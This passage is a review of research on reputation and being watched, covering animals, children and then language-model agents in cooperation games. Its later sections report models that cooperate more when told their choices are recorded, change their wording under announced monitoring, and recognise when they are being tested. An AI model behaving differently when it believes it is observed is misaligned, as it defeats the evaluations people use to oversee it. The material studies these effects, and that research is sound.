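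Studies of helping itself have not found the cleaners' pattern. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes a 2018 experiment in which these small monkeys shared more food with the young when alone with them than when other group members were present. If the marmosets had been sharing to improve their reputations, they should have shared more in front of the group. They may have felt less need to share when others could do it, as people sometimes do in a crowd.

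Sociable weavers are African birds that help to feed other pairs' chicks. Researchers played recordings to them to simulate the presence of an unknown potential mate. According to *Is provisioning rate of parents and helpers influenced by the simulated presence of novel individuals?* (2025), neither parents nor helpers brought more food. A recorded call may be a poor substitute for a real observer, though, and the researchers recommend better methods.

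### Five-year-olds and chimpanzees

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave 96 children sheets to fill with stickers. Half were one sticker short and could steal one from a sheet meant for another child. The rest had a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for a child who needed it. Some children were alone, while an unfamiliar, slightly older child watched the others from 1.5 metres away. The study also tested 14 chimpanzees, which could pull a rope that moved food either into or out of the reach of a low-ranking female, with or without a high-ranking male watching.

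| | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children who could steal | 24% stole | 4% stole |
| Children who could help | 11% helped | 28% helped |
| Chimpanzees who could steal | 23% stole | 20% stole |
| Chimpanzees who could help | 36% helped | 34% helped |

These are percentages of trials. Engelmann and colleagues used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.02 for stealing and 0.07 for helping. Two-sided tests would roughly double both, so only the effect on stealing is reasonably clear. Some children may also have feared that the observer would tell an adult. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely because the observer was another child. Fear of punishment also would not explain more helping, but the evidence for more helping is weaker.

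An audience barely changed the chimpanzees' behaviour, with differences of only one or two pulls of the rope in 56 trials per condition. But their task was not equivalent to the children's. A child who stole got a sticker, while a chimpanzee that "stole" moved the food to where nobody could eat it. Engelmann and colleagues designed it this way because they expected chimpanzees to take food from a subordinate almost every time if they could eat it. As a result, the chimpanzees had little temptation to steal, even when nobody was watching.

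The chimpanzees also gave up almost nothing by helping, and they had no clear reason to expect the watching male to reward it. Engelmann and colleagues argue that these differences cannot explain the results. Their claim seems too confident, because people also respond less to being watched when observers have no use for what they see.

Engelmann and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees lack both the motivation and the ability to think about what another individual thinks of them. They may be right, but cleaner fish show that an animal can adjust its behavior to an audience without such thinking if it gets enough feedback.

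### When children start to care who knows

Another experiment from the same year, reported in *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), separated the effect of being seen from the effect of having one's choice known. Thirty-two five-year-olds each decided whether a classmate got one sticker or four, and the choice did not affect the child's own stickers. In some trials the stickers were in opaque containers, so the classmate could not tell what the options were. For half of the children, a screen also hid the classmate.

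| | Transparent containers | Opaque containers |
|---|---|---|
| **Classmate in view** | 67% generous | 30% generous |
| **Classmate behind a screen** | 30% generous | 14% generous |

Children were generous more than half the time only when the classmate could see everything. An adult experimenter knew the options in all four conditions, so being seen by somebody was not enough to make the children generous. Calling the task a game with a prize may have made them competitive, which would explain why they so often gave less even though giving more would not have reduced their own reward. Because the observer was also the recipient, the children may have been worried about annoying the classmate rather than about their wider reputation.

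Rapp, Engelmann and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children's Reputational Strategies in a Peer Group Context*, came closer to testing recorded decisions. They seated 144 four- and five-year-olds in groups of four, with barriers between them, and gave each child ten stickers to keep or share with another kindergarten. The children couldn't see what others in their group gave. But some groups knew that a screen would later show a picture of the child who had shared most, and other groups knew it would show the child who had shared least. In control groups, it would show a child picked at random.

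In a study by Rapp and colleagues, four-year-olds shared an average of 2.4 stickers in the control groups, 3.9 when the least generous child's picture would appear and 4.7 when the most generous child's would. Both increases were statistically significant. Children can therefore respond to a future audience at four, before most of them can explain why. The study excluded 11 four-year-olds who could not say whose picture would appear, so the finding may not apply to all children that age.

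The evidence for younger children is weaker. Rapp and colleagues cite a study in which telling children they had a good reputation reduced cheating at age five but not at three or four. Kelsey, Grossmann and Vaish reported in *Early Reputation Management* (2018) that three-year-olds shared more after seeing pictures of eyes, but according to Rapp and colleagues this happened only if the children were already familiar with such pictures. Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015) tested 42 five-year-olds in *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* and found that the children gave more when an experimenter watched them, but that pictures of eyes had no effect.

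The preregistered study *If she watches, I will share* (Christner, Sticker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether being watched increases sharing by making children think about themselves. It assigned 161 children aged five to eight to share while watching themselves, while another child watched, or while nobody did. Children shared more when another child was present, but not when they watched themselves. At this age, the opinions of others therefore seem to matter more than self-image, which has been hard to rule out as an explanation in experiments with adults.

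Children also learn to improve their reputation without behaving better. *Being honest won't pay* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five-year-olds kept most of their stickers and then exaggerated to another child how many they had shared. Children did not begin to predict that other people would lie to look generous until around seven. In interviews, they do not usually talk about concern for their reputation until about eight.

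### Do children reward good records?

From about six months of age, infants prefer a puppet that has helped another puppet to one that has hindered it, but they give up nothing by reaching for the helper. *Children consider others' need and reputation in costly sharing decisions* (Blakey, 2025) tested whether children would give up something of their own to reward a good record. In the study, 186 children aged three to nine heard about a character who either had no stickers or already had some, and they could share 15 stickers with the character over six trials. They then did the same with a new character, who was equally needy but either did or did not share with friends.

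Children gave the new character 1.05 more stickers than the previous one if the new character shared, and 0.39 more if it did not. The gap of about two-thirds of a sticker was statistically significant (p = 0.035) but small. In Blakey's two direct comparisons of equally needy characters, the ones who shared received slightly more, but neither difference was significant. A character's need had a larger and clearer effect than whether it shared.

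The children gave up stickers for someone who could never repay them, and gave more to someone who had been good to others. This evidence is modest, but it is of a kind that the cleaner fish cannot provide. The children learned about the character through words, so the experiment does not show whether children would do this without language.

### Shared ancestry or separate origins

Cleaner fish and humans both show audience effects although they are very distantly related, while chimpanzees, our closest relatives, showed none in an experiment with 14 animals. If that pattern holds, the effects in cleaner fish and humans probably evolved or developed separately, in species where individuals depend on being chosen by others. One experiment of that size cannot settle whether the effects have a shared ancestry or separate origins. Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2025), in *Audience effects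 in sooty mangabey agonistic behavior*, also treat the question as open, because researchers have studied few primates other than apes and few other mammals.

Children respond to an audience from an early age, but the response may not be innate. By the age of four, they have had years of praise and scolding. Most of the children in these experiments also lived in Germany, the United States or Japan. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a 2021 review, reports that the skills people use to manage and judge reputations emerge at different ages and vary between societies. Even in cleaner fish, a behaviour that looks like an adaptation seems to depend on where the fish grew up.

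A fairer test would put chimpanzees in the position of cleaner fish, watched by a potential partner. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees who needed help with a task chose partners they knew were good collaborators. Researchers could let such a chimpanzee watch two others work with somebody else before choosing between them, and test whether those two cooperate more when it is watching. If they do, the human concern with being judged may have begun as a way of getting chosen as a partner, before our ancestors could talk about one another.

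## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do next. Researchers study how these agents handle reputation partly because agents working for different people and firms increasingly deal with one another. Experimenters control the description each agent reads, so they can easily change a recipient's record or tell a donor that its choice is anonymous. However, the agents cannot spend the points they win, so how much the points affect their choices depends on the prompt and the model's training.

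### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a version of the donation game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. Donors could give away any share of what they had, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between donor and recipient and never met the same partner twice. Donors saw what share the recipient had last given, what share the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back.

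After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and replaced the others. Vallinder and Hughes continued this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Only agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations, averaging thousands of units by the end of the best runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents ended with a few hundred units at most, and GPT-4o agents with a few dozen.

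These totals exaggerate the differences in generosity, because each gift doubles and the recipient can then pass it on. Agents finish with an average of about 390 units if they all always give 50%, and about 5,400 if they all always give 80%.

Results also varied between runs of the same model. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. The first generations in those runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs enough initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. Such a threshold would resemble the minimum share of discriminators in the 1998 models, but five runs are too few to establish one.

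An agent that gives more than the others ends up poorer unless they reward it. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that the Claude agents rewarded good records. One late Claude strategy opened with a gift of 62%, compared with 6% for a late GPT-4o strategy. The Claude strategy then based most of each gift on what the recipient had last given.

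When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift instead of a longer record, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. The longer record may have helped donors excuse justified refusals, or it may just have shown them how generous the population was.

### Gossip between agents

Later experiments let agents describe one another in words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, a system in which the recipient posts a public message about the donor after each encounter. The message takes one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Future donors read these messages before deciding whether to help.

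Agents were prompted to pursue their own long-term interest, and no pair met twice. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
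| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased cooperation with every model. The averages for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are imprecise, with standard errors of more than 20 percentage points. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor per run, so the experiment shows that cooperation can start but gives little evidence about how long it would last.

The comparison does not show whether agents were rewarding recipients' good records or protecting their own records, because gossip both informs donors about recipients and records the donors' own choices. Zhu and colleagues could separate these motives, as the Zurich experiment did, by exempting some agents from gossip and telling everyone which ones.

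The agents responded to records to some extent. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. The researchers also added two agents that always refused, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents checked gossip against their own experience and discounted the false reports, so they still earned more than these two.

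Cooperation fell sharply when agents could gossip only by sending a 1 or a 0, unless the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative. Even then, several language models cooperated less than they did with full messages. In the mathematical models, everybody knows what a good score means. Agents exchanging words can infer this from the messages, because words such as "selfish" and "trustworthy" express a judgement as well as report an act.

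### Reputation compared with other arrangements

Reputation was much less effective at promoting cooperation in a benchmark that compared it with other arrangements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

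| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single encounter, no records | 0.07 |
| New partners, whose own past rounds are visible | 0.32 |
| New partners, with the histories of their earlier partners as well | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator to whom players can delegate their choice | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 |

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, and the software then enforced the winning proposal. The high payoffs in the last two rows therefore depend on an enforcement system that strangers may not have.

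In theory, reputation could also have sustained full cooperation. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation when everyone knows the relevant histories. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection is also stable, so full cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

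Mixing models may partly explain the poor results for reputation. GPT-4o sometimes made random choices to "stay unpredictable", and agents that punish such a partner damage their own records, as in the image-scoring models with errors. Information about earlier partners should reduce this problem, but payoffs were slightly lower when agents had it. The uncertainty in the two averages (±0.14 and ±0.10) is larger than the gap between them, so the extra information may have made no difference. The longer histories may also have been hard for the agents to use, since shorter histories improved cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

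Agents defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. These results suggest that agents punished bad records but did not reward good ones. However, partners lack a history only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation after that round would also produce the difference between partners who had just cooperated and those with no history.

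In CoopEval, agents under the reputation systems tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though a good record is then worth less. This result is harder to reconcile with strategic concern for reputation. In ALIGN, agents generally cooperated more when the future mattered more, as the theory predicts. They also received explicit verdicts on one another, whereas agents in CoopEval had to interpret lists of past actions.

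### Reputation without much gossip

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from a reputation system called RepuNet. They gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents either prosocial or self-interested personalities. After each encounter, an agent wrote an opinion of its partner and an estimate of its own reputation. It could also gossip, and it decided whether to stay connected to the partner.

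Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played an investment game and faced a scenario about joining an energy-saving programme similar to the one in California. Ren and colleagues also ran each game with parts of the system removed. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds.

| System | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
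| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip had little effect, even though agents then formed opinions only of partners they had met themselves. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from remembering partners and choosing whom to meet again. This is closer to direct reciprocity, or to the way cleaner fish's clients choose partners, than to indirect reciprocity.

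The written accounts of an agent's own reputation might also have contributed, because they reminded the agent that others were judging it. RepuNet's tests did not remove these accounts separately from the opinions about partners.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. In ALIGN, chat models tended to comment neutrally on defectors, while reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mostly criticised them. Donors have little basis for refusing anyone when gossip seldom mentions bad conduct, which may help explain why gossip added so little to RepuNet.

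*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that an individual agent's good record can also outweigh group loyalty. The study covered about 4,400 small societies of agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The agents belonged to arbitrary groups, played ten rounds of a point-sharing game and then made single decisions that differed in only one detail. They favoured members of their own group mainly after seeing those members favour one another.

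In the same experiments, the effect of a bare group label, reported in earlier work, collapsed once agents could keep the points for themselves. Decisions that require no sacrifice can therefore be misleading, and expressing a preference for a well-regarded partner is much weaker evidence of indirect reciprocity than giving up points to help one.

### How models judge donors

Agents may respond to reputations without agreeing on how people earn them. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested this by giving 21 models a set of 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who either helped or refused to help a recipient. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

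All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing to help one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but gave mixed verdicts on refusing, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

Among the exceptions, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between image scoring and shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

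The models' mixed verdicts on justified refusals may reflect a neutral view. When Yamamoto and colleagues let people rate donors on a scale, the median rating for a justified refusal was at the midpoint. A model with a similar view that had to answer "good" or "bad" might give each answer about half the time, which would look like a rule halfway between image scoring and standing. Allowing the answer "neither" would show whether the models are inconsistent or neutral.

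The study also simulated how people would behave if they judged one another by the models' rules. When opinions were shared and the benefit was five times the cost, cooperation was about 96% under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. The rule used by Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation of those tested when opinions were shared, but the least, almost none, when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced a moderate level in both cases.

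Prompts could change the rules the models used. When told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which is sensible when opinions are private but would produce less cooperation than simple standing when they are shared.

Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the setting of the story made a larger difference. Two people with the same record could therefore get different reputations. This matters most if many people rely on the same model, because they would share its bias.

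These results concern only judgement. A model that calls a justified refusal good when asked might still not help the person who refused, particularly if helping means losing points. Testing this would require the same models to judge donors and then play against them.

### Recorded and anonymous choices

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether recording changes agents' cooperation. They used five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three were reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, were ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow users' requests.

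Each trial was a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. The agent saw the stranger's recent choices and an image score from −5 to +5.

In half of the trials, the agent was told in the prompt that its choice would be recorded, change its image score and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, it was told that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. Like the Zurich experiment, this design varies the partner's record separately from the visibility of the actor's choice.

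| Difference in cooperation | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Partner with a high score (+3 to +5) instead of a low one (−5 to −3) | +53.2 points | +37.2 points |
| Recorded choice instead of an anonymous one | +11.6 points | +3.9 points |

Both groups of models responded much more to the partner's record than to whether their own choice was recorded. Reasoning models cooperated more in recorded trials at most scores. Instruction-tuned models showed a less reliable difference, and at some scores cooperated more when their choice was anonymous.

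The smaller effect could be due to chance. If each column is based on 1,000 trials, half of them recorded, random variation would often produce a gap of 3.9 points but very rarely one of 11.6. In anonymous trials, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4, which Jung and colleagues interpret as a tendency to exploit trustworthy partners. This finding deserves little weight because there were only about 45 anonymous trials at each score, so chance could easily produce a small reversal.

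The difference between the two groups may also have little to do with reasoning. The comparison is between three models and two others, with different developers and training. A better comparison would use the same model with reasoning switched on and off, as Tewolde and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Flash.

Even 11.6 points is less than a third of the 37-point effect among the Zurich students. But the students could earn money from a good score, while the agents in SODE never played the future opponents the prompt mentioned. An agent maximizing only its points in the single round it played would defect in both conditions.

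In a separate set of repeated games, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out the expected payoffs. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting earns p + 1 more, which is between 1 and 2 points. A good record would have to be worth at least that much in later rounds to justify cooperating, but the calculations left out any effect on those rounds.

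### Other explanations for the effect

An agent might cooperate more in recorded trials because it expects a good reputation to benefit it later, or because it takes the notice in those trials as an instruction. In that notice, agents read that choosing C would add 1 to their reputation and choosing D would subtract 1. The anonymous notice did not include this rule. An agent might treat +1 as a target, or even confuse it with the payoff, and choose C without thinking about future partners.

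Experimenters could check this by stating the scoring rule in both notices and adding to one that nobody will ever see the score. They could also reverse the rule, so that defecting raises the score. If agents then defected more when recorded, they would be trying to raise the score rather than earn a reputation for helping others.

The agents could also be imitating patterns in human writing without working out what a reputation is worth. Language models learn from text that includes stories of people who behave better in public and accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the SODE prompt named the game and used the standard letters C and D. Unfamiliar labels would help rule this out, but a better test would change the value of a good record while keeping the social situation the same.

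Zhu and colleagues came close to such a test by telling some agents how many rounds the game would last. In theory, a good record then loses its value, because nobody has a reason to help in the last round, or therefore to protect their reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. Reasoning models mostly stopped cooperating, even with gossip, while some chat models continued. The reasoning models were clearly responding to more than having an audience. But textbooks present this last-round argument too, so the models may have recognised a familiar problem instead of working out the answer.

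Prompt wording can also change behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding agents that maximising the payoff of one round may not produce the highest total. In repeated games, this reminder raised the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and exploitative partners from 53 to 80 points, but it did not help Llama-3.1-8B. Jung and colleagues did not report trying the reminder in the recorded and anonymous trials, where it might have increased the observability effect.

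The choice of game matters just as much. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, with no communication or enforcement. Cooperation was 100% for Claude, 99.7% for GPT-4o, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. In CoopEval's single encounters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. GPT-4o also gave less with each generation in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game. Because a model's cooperation rate can vary this much between games, an observability effect measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

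### Being watched changes the wording

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, but did not measure cooperation. They ran 100 debates in which four agents discussed for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The prompts in each debate gave one of five accounts of who was observing the agents, with 20 debates for each account.

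The researchers measured message length and vocabulary variety, defined as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The middle column of the table shows how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| What the prompt said about observers | Rise in variety of vocabulary | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 |
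| The debate is monitored and evaluated, with no observer named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating it | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring it | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience but are not monitoring it | 17.7% | 1,239 |

For vocabulary, only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both of those prompts mentioned university researchers. The simplest comparison, between debates monitored by researchers and unmonitored debates, showed no significant difference. The difference between human and automated observers was also not significant, so the evidence does not support the conclusion that human evaluation has a stronger effect.

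The effect on message length was clearer. Agents with an audience wrote longer messages than agents in any other condition, though only by about 3%. Emotional tone did not differ significantly.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that the average rise in vocabulary in a second run differed from the first by at most half a percentage point in each of four conditions. With 20 debates per condition and the variation seen between debates, independent runs would typically differ by about 2 points, so the two runs may not have been fully independent.

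The prompt for unmonitored debates said, under the heading "CRITICAL NOTICE", that the agents were "absolutely NOT" under observation. Such an emphatic denial may have unintentionally drawn their attention to observation, much as the boxes did in Hoffman's dictator game. A prompt that did not mention observers would have been a useful baseline.

The experiment shows that some descriptions of an audience can slightly change how GPT-5.2 writes. It provides no evidence about whether being observed makes the model more cooperative, because nobody in the debates could help or refuse to help anyone.

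### When an agent recognises a test

An agent told that its choice is anonymous may still behave as if it were being watched. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some say so in their written reasoning. Studies reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) link this recognition to safer behaviour, in particular to refusing harmful requests more often.

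Feng and colleagues altered 5,000 of the internal units most closely associated with such remarks in the model QwQ-32B. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. The remarks themselves explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from a component of the same units that directly promotes refusal. Test recognition and caution therefore share some internal mechanisms, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

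A bare payoff table with an announcement about anonymity looks a lot like a test. If recognising a test made agents more cooperative, anonymous trials would overstate how much they cooperate when they believe nobody is watching. Feng and colleagues studied harmful requests, not cooperation, so whether this happens in donation games is unknown. Researchers could find out by hiding the choice inside ordinary work. For example, an agent could find another agent's broken file and decide whether to spend part of its own budget repairing it, in some trials with a log that other agents will read and in others without one.

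### Which models the experiments cover

Jung and colleagues compared recorded and anonymous cooperation only in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The newest models named in the other experiments, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Neither CoopEval nor the debates compared recorded with anonymous donations, so the size of the observability effect has not been measured in today's leading models.

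Results from small models might understate the effect of observability. An agent that always correctly calculated its own advantage would help only for the sake of its record, so it would show the largest possible effect. With ALIGN, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to this pattern. Neither cooperated without gossip, but with it their cooperation rates were 98% and 100%, respectively. Some of that increase may have come from agents learning about recipients, but it is far larger than any effect SODE found.

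Developers might instead train stronger models to help others whether or not anyone is watching, in which case recording a choice would have little effect on how the models behave.
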